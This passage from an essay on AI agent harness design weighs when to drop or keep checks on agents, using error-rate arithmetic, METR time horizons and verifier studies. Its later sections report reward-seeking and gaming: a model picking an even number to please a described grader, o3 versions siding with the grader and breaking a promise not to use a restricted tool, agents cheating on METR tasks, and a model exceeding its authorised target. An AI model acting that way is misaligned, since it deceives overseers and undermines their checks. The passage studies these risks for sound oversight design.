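These numbers assume that the designer can detect every error. With a verifier that catches 60 percent of errors, they rise by about two thirds. The test is also strict, because an agent that gets 5 percent of its tasks wrong is good enough for the first row but would produce 35 consecutive correct results only about one time in six. A larger sample that allows for a few errors is fairer. For irreversible actions, most designers will never collect enough evidence, so it makes sense to keep the check. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* suggests user confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse, even though it urges developers to strip down their harnesses.

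Once the evidence is good enough, the designer should remove one check at a time, as Rajasekaran learned to do. Two checks may catch many of the same errors, so removing one does little harm, even when removing both would let those errors through. The designer therefore has to measure again after each removal, over enough runs to tell a real change from chance.

The Claude Code team followed a similar process when it cut back on human code review. Wu told Willison that people at first reviewed every change alongside an automated reviewer. The team stopped reviewing particular files by hand once the automated reviewer was catching all the problems in changes to them. This took more than six months, and an owner must still approve every change to the most critical code. When a faulty change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases for the automated reviewer. Wu gave no error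 rates, so it is unclear how well the process has worked, but the team does base each decision to stop human review on the automated reviewer's record with that part of the code.

After removing a check, the designer should keep running it on a random sample of the work. If the agent chose the sample, or if the designer looked only at suspicious cases, the error rate in the sample wouldn't reflect the rest. Suppose an agent completes 50 tasks a day and the harness checks one in ten, using a verifier that catches 60 percent of errors and raises no false alarms. The designer will restore the full check if the verifier flags three or more errors in ten days. At an error rate of 2 percent, this would happen by chance in about 2 percent of ten-day periods. If the error rate jumped to 10 percent, the designer would restore the check within ten days about 58 percent of the time.

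By then, the agent would have produced about 50 faulty results, and the sample would have caught only about three. That may be acceptable for display errors, but not for payment errors. Where mistakes are expensive, the designer needs to check a larger sample or keep checking everything.

After some changes, designers should bring checks back before any errors appear. Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting agents at regular intervals, because databases, tools and data formats change after the first test. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that limit an agent's autonomy, which developers would have to renew after changing the model, its tools or its working environment. A new model may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well. The Claude Code team runs its full set of test cases before switching models. A designer without such a set can restore the old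 checks until the new model has its own track record.

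## How will the balance shift as models improve?

Some people who build agents expect the harness to gradually disappear as models learn to check their own work, while others expect checks to move to harder tasks. Microsoft wants people to keep certain controls no matter how capable models become.

The first two expectations can both be right. Rajasekaran at Anthropic, who simplified an app builder when a better model came out, thinks developers can solve some problems just by waiting for the next model. But better models also make more ambitious harnesses possible, and Rajasekaran thinks the range of useful designs moves rather than shrinks as models improve.

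### Fewer checks per step, more per task

When a check takes as much effort as one step, the spacing formula gives a best interval of about √(1/p) steps, so a task of n steps needs about n·√p checks. The harness can therefore seem to shrink and grow at once, because checks get further apart as p falls, but their total number can still rise if tasks get long enough.

| | Older model | Better model, same task | Better model, longer task |
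|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Steps in the task | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Best interval between checks | 10 steps | 31 steps | 31 steps |
| Checks per task | 10 | 3 | 32 |
| Chance of no errors without checks | 37% | 90% | 37% |
| Extra work for checks and repairs | 22 steps | 6 steps | 65 steps |

The number of checks would fall from ten to three if the developer kept giving the agent the same 100-step task, but rise to 32 if the developer moved on to 1,000-step tasks. The better model makes a tenth as many errors per step, but the longer task has ten times as many steps, so the model still makes about one error per task. Without checks, it would fail the 1,000-step task as often as the older model failed the 100-step task.

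The checks become a smaller burden relative to the work. Checking and repairs add 22 percent to the short task with the older model and about 6 percent to the long task with the better one.

The number of checks per task could rise or fall, depending on how much longer tasks become. If the error rate falls tenfold, the number of checks per task rises only if tasks become more than about 3.2 times as long. If tasks become ten times as long, the error rate has to fall a hundredfold to keep the number of checks the same.

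Harder work may also take more effort to check. If each check on the 1,000-step task took as much effort as ten steps, the best interval would be about 100 steps. The task would then need only ten checks, the same number as the original task, but together they would take ten times the effort.

### How fast are tasks growing?

METR's time horizons measure how long a task an agent can complete, based on the time a human would take to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent should succeed half the time on tasks at its 50 percent horizon and 80 percent of the time on tasks at its 80 percent horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for several recent models.

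| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

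These figures don't cover the stronger models that companies have released since. The 50 percent horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, and at that rate it grows tenfold in about 14 months. The rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), different assumptions about how long people need for the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in those task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

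The 80 percent horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50 percent horizon, so it is still four to ten times shorter. If people use each new model on tasks near its 50 percent horizon, about half of the attempts will still fail, and someone will have to identify the failures.

Many tasks need a success rate far above 80 percent before an agent can do them without review. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because an accurate one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending a standard curve through Mythos Preview's 50 and 80 percent horizons gives a 99 percent horizon of between three and four minutes. But METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raise the 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. Applying the maximum of both changes raises the 99 percent estimate to about an hour and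 a half, so these figures are too uncertain to set a safe limit for unchecked work.

METR's scoring also needs more checking as agents take on longer tasks. On tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that had counted as successes, according to Metavert's account of a METR report from May 2026. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's 50 percent horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It uses models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, but several people review each flagged run before METR decides the score.

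Success on real work has risen quickly too. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) measures how often agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The top score rose from 2.5 percent at first to 41.3 percent by November 2026. Agents are now far more useful, but a client who accepted every project unchecked would still get substandard work more than half the time. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

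The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the improvement may come from people getting better at choosing what to delegate.

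Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how much agents can do reliably. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. The horizon is about 12 minutes in OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes in Google's, which is 133 and 177 times shorter. The comparison isn't exact, partly because employees may delegate tasks that no agent could complete.

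The expectation that checks will move to harder tasks depends on people giving better models harder work. That seems to be happening at OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents handle increasingly complex tasks. The expectation would be wrong if errors fell faster than the square of the growth in task length, so that tasks grew longer but each needed fewer checks. It would also be wrong if an outside evaluator no longer improved results on the hardest tasks the newest model can do.

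### Does checking improve as fast as producing?

Developers can phase out the harness only if models become good at finding faults as well as avoiding them. So far, progress has been fastest where checking was already easy. Epoch AI found that three measures of AI capability had accelerated, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Developers in these fields can therefore use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when a grader scores its output highly. This training is harder to apply without a cheap and accurate grader.

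Models improve fastest on tasks that a program can already check easily, so a designer who replaces those outside checks with the model's own saves relatively little. Outside checks take more effort on tasks that require judgement, so removing them would save more, but models are also worse at judging their own work on these tasks.

Mathematics shows how useful a reliable verifier can be. When a model writes a proof in a formal language, a program can check every step, as accurately for a hard proof as for an easy one. People still need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant. Ordinary written proofs don't get this check. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, many with formal versions. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A proof checker would have rejected an argument that depended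 on a wrong sign.

Models are much less dependable as judges of research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both skills matter for checking because a verifier often has to devise a test or assess an argument.

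*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40 and 60 percent, so the rerun is weak evidence that models have become worse judges. But it gives no sign that they have become better, even though they improved rapidly at mathematics and coding over the same months.

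Agents do some kinds of checking well. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the company's models. Watching for known signs of trouble may be easier than building something complicated, and it is a different skill from judging whether a new research idea is good.

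A verifier also has to act on what it finds. In early versions of Rajasekaran's app builder, the evaluator sometimes found a real fault, then decided it didn't matter and approved the work. Making the evaluator stricter took several rounds of reading its logs and rewriting its instructions. Rajasekaran found this much easier than making the generator critical of its own work, which is a reason to keep the two roles separate even when the same model fills both.

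People can't make up for weak verifiers by reading everything. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of about 46 hours (5.7 eight-hour workdays) per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. Running time doesn't measure useful work, but a researcher can't follow 46 hours of activity in a day. If the work keeps growing, people will have to check a smaller share of it and rely on automatic verifiers to select what they review.

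Researchers could test whether models are learning to check themselves by giving each new model the same mix of correct and faulty solutions. The errors need to be the same for every model because stronger agents leave subtler ones in their own work. If newer models detected no more of the faults, or detected more only by rejecting more correct solutions, that would be evidence against the expectation that the harness will gradually disappear.

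### Could a better model become a worse judge of when to check?

Training could also make a model less willing to look for certain errors. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly, which may differ from what the developers intended, so a model can learn to pursue high scores from the grader. Researchers call this reward-seeking. In one example from OpenAI, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the conversation described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

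Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured this tendency by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while the user preferred ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated

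grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy used comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the user would have a negative gap. The grader's preference has to conflict with the user's because, with only one instruction, the researchers couldn't tell whether a model was trying to please the grader or had inferred that the user wanted the same thing.

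They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed small. The method also worked on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to exploit its grader. That model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

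The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, where a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task it couldn't complete without that tool. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version of o3 than in the early version.

The result from Højmark and colleagues suggests a way that agent-chosen checks could fail, although they did not test when agents check their work. Suppose an agent is trained to fix a bug in spreadsheet exports, and the grader tests only small files. If the agent aims to fix the bug, it would also test a large file when it had doubts. If it aims to get a high score, it gains nothing from the extra test, which can't raise its score and may reveal a fault that it would have to repair or report. A more capable agent may predict the grader's tests more accurately,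 and so skip the checks that would find what those tests miss.

This is a reason to have something other than the generator decide when some checks happen. That isn't enough if developers then train the model on the outside verifier's verdicts, because training would reward the model for satisfying the verifier, as it does with any other grader. Designers could keep some checks out of training and run them on a random sample of work, so that the agent can't learn which parts will escape review.

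Newer models may have less of this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may also do well on such tests by behaving as it thinks the grader wants, so we can't tell from the score alone why a model stayed within its limits.

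Researchers could test whether an agent chooses its checks to suit the grader by teaching two copies of the agent opposite beliefs about which files the grader examines. If both copies tested those files equally often, even late in training, there would be much less reason to fear that a better model will choose its checks badly in this way.

### Which checks might stay?

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models in September 2026. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had taken a similar position before. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build very capable systems that remain subordinate and controllable.

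Under the break-even rule, any check stops being worth running once errors are so rare that the check takes more resources than it saves. But where an error would do serious harm, the designer may never collect enough correct results to show that errors are that rare.

Microsoft also bases its position on who should have authority, which doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong. A model could choose a good moment to release new software and still have no right to make that decision for the company. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems, even though agents do more of the research. In an example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, choosing its own checks and testing its work, then asked an engineer to decide whether to deploy the repair.

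The prediction that people will keep these decisions can be tested, unlike the view that they should. Microsoft published its draft before using it in training, so it had not yet faced pressure to relax rules that often make a model fail tasks. OpenAI aims by March 2028 to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. If its agents were then deploying new systems without a person's approval, the prediction would have failed at OpenAI. It could also fail less visibly, if people kept approving deployments but rarely stopped a bad one. Companies could measure this by occasionally submitting a deployment with a known fault and recording whether anyone rejects it.
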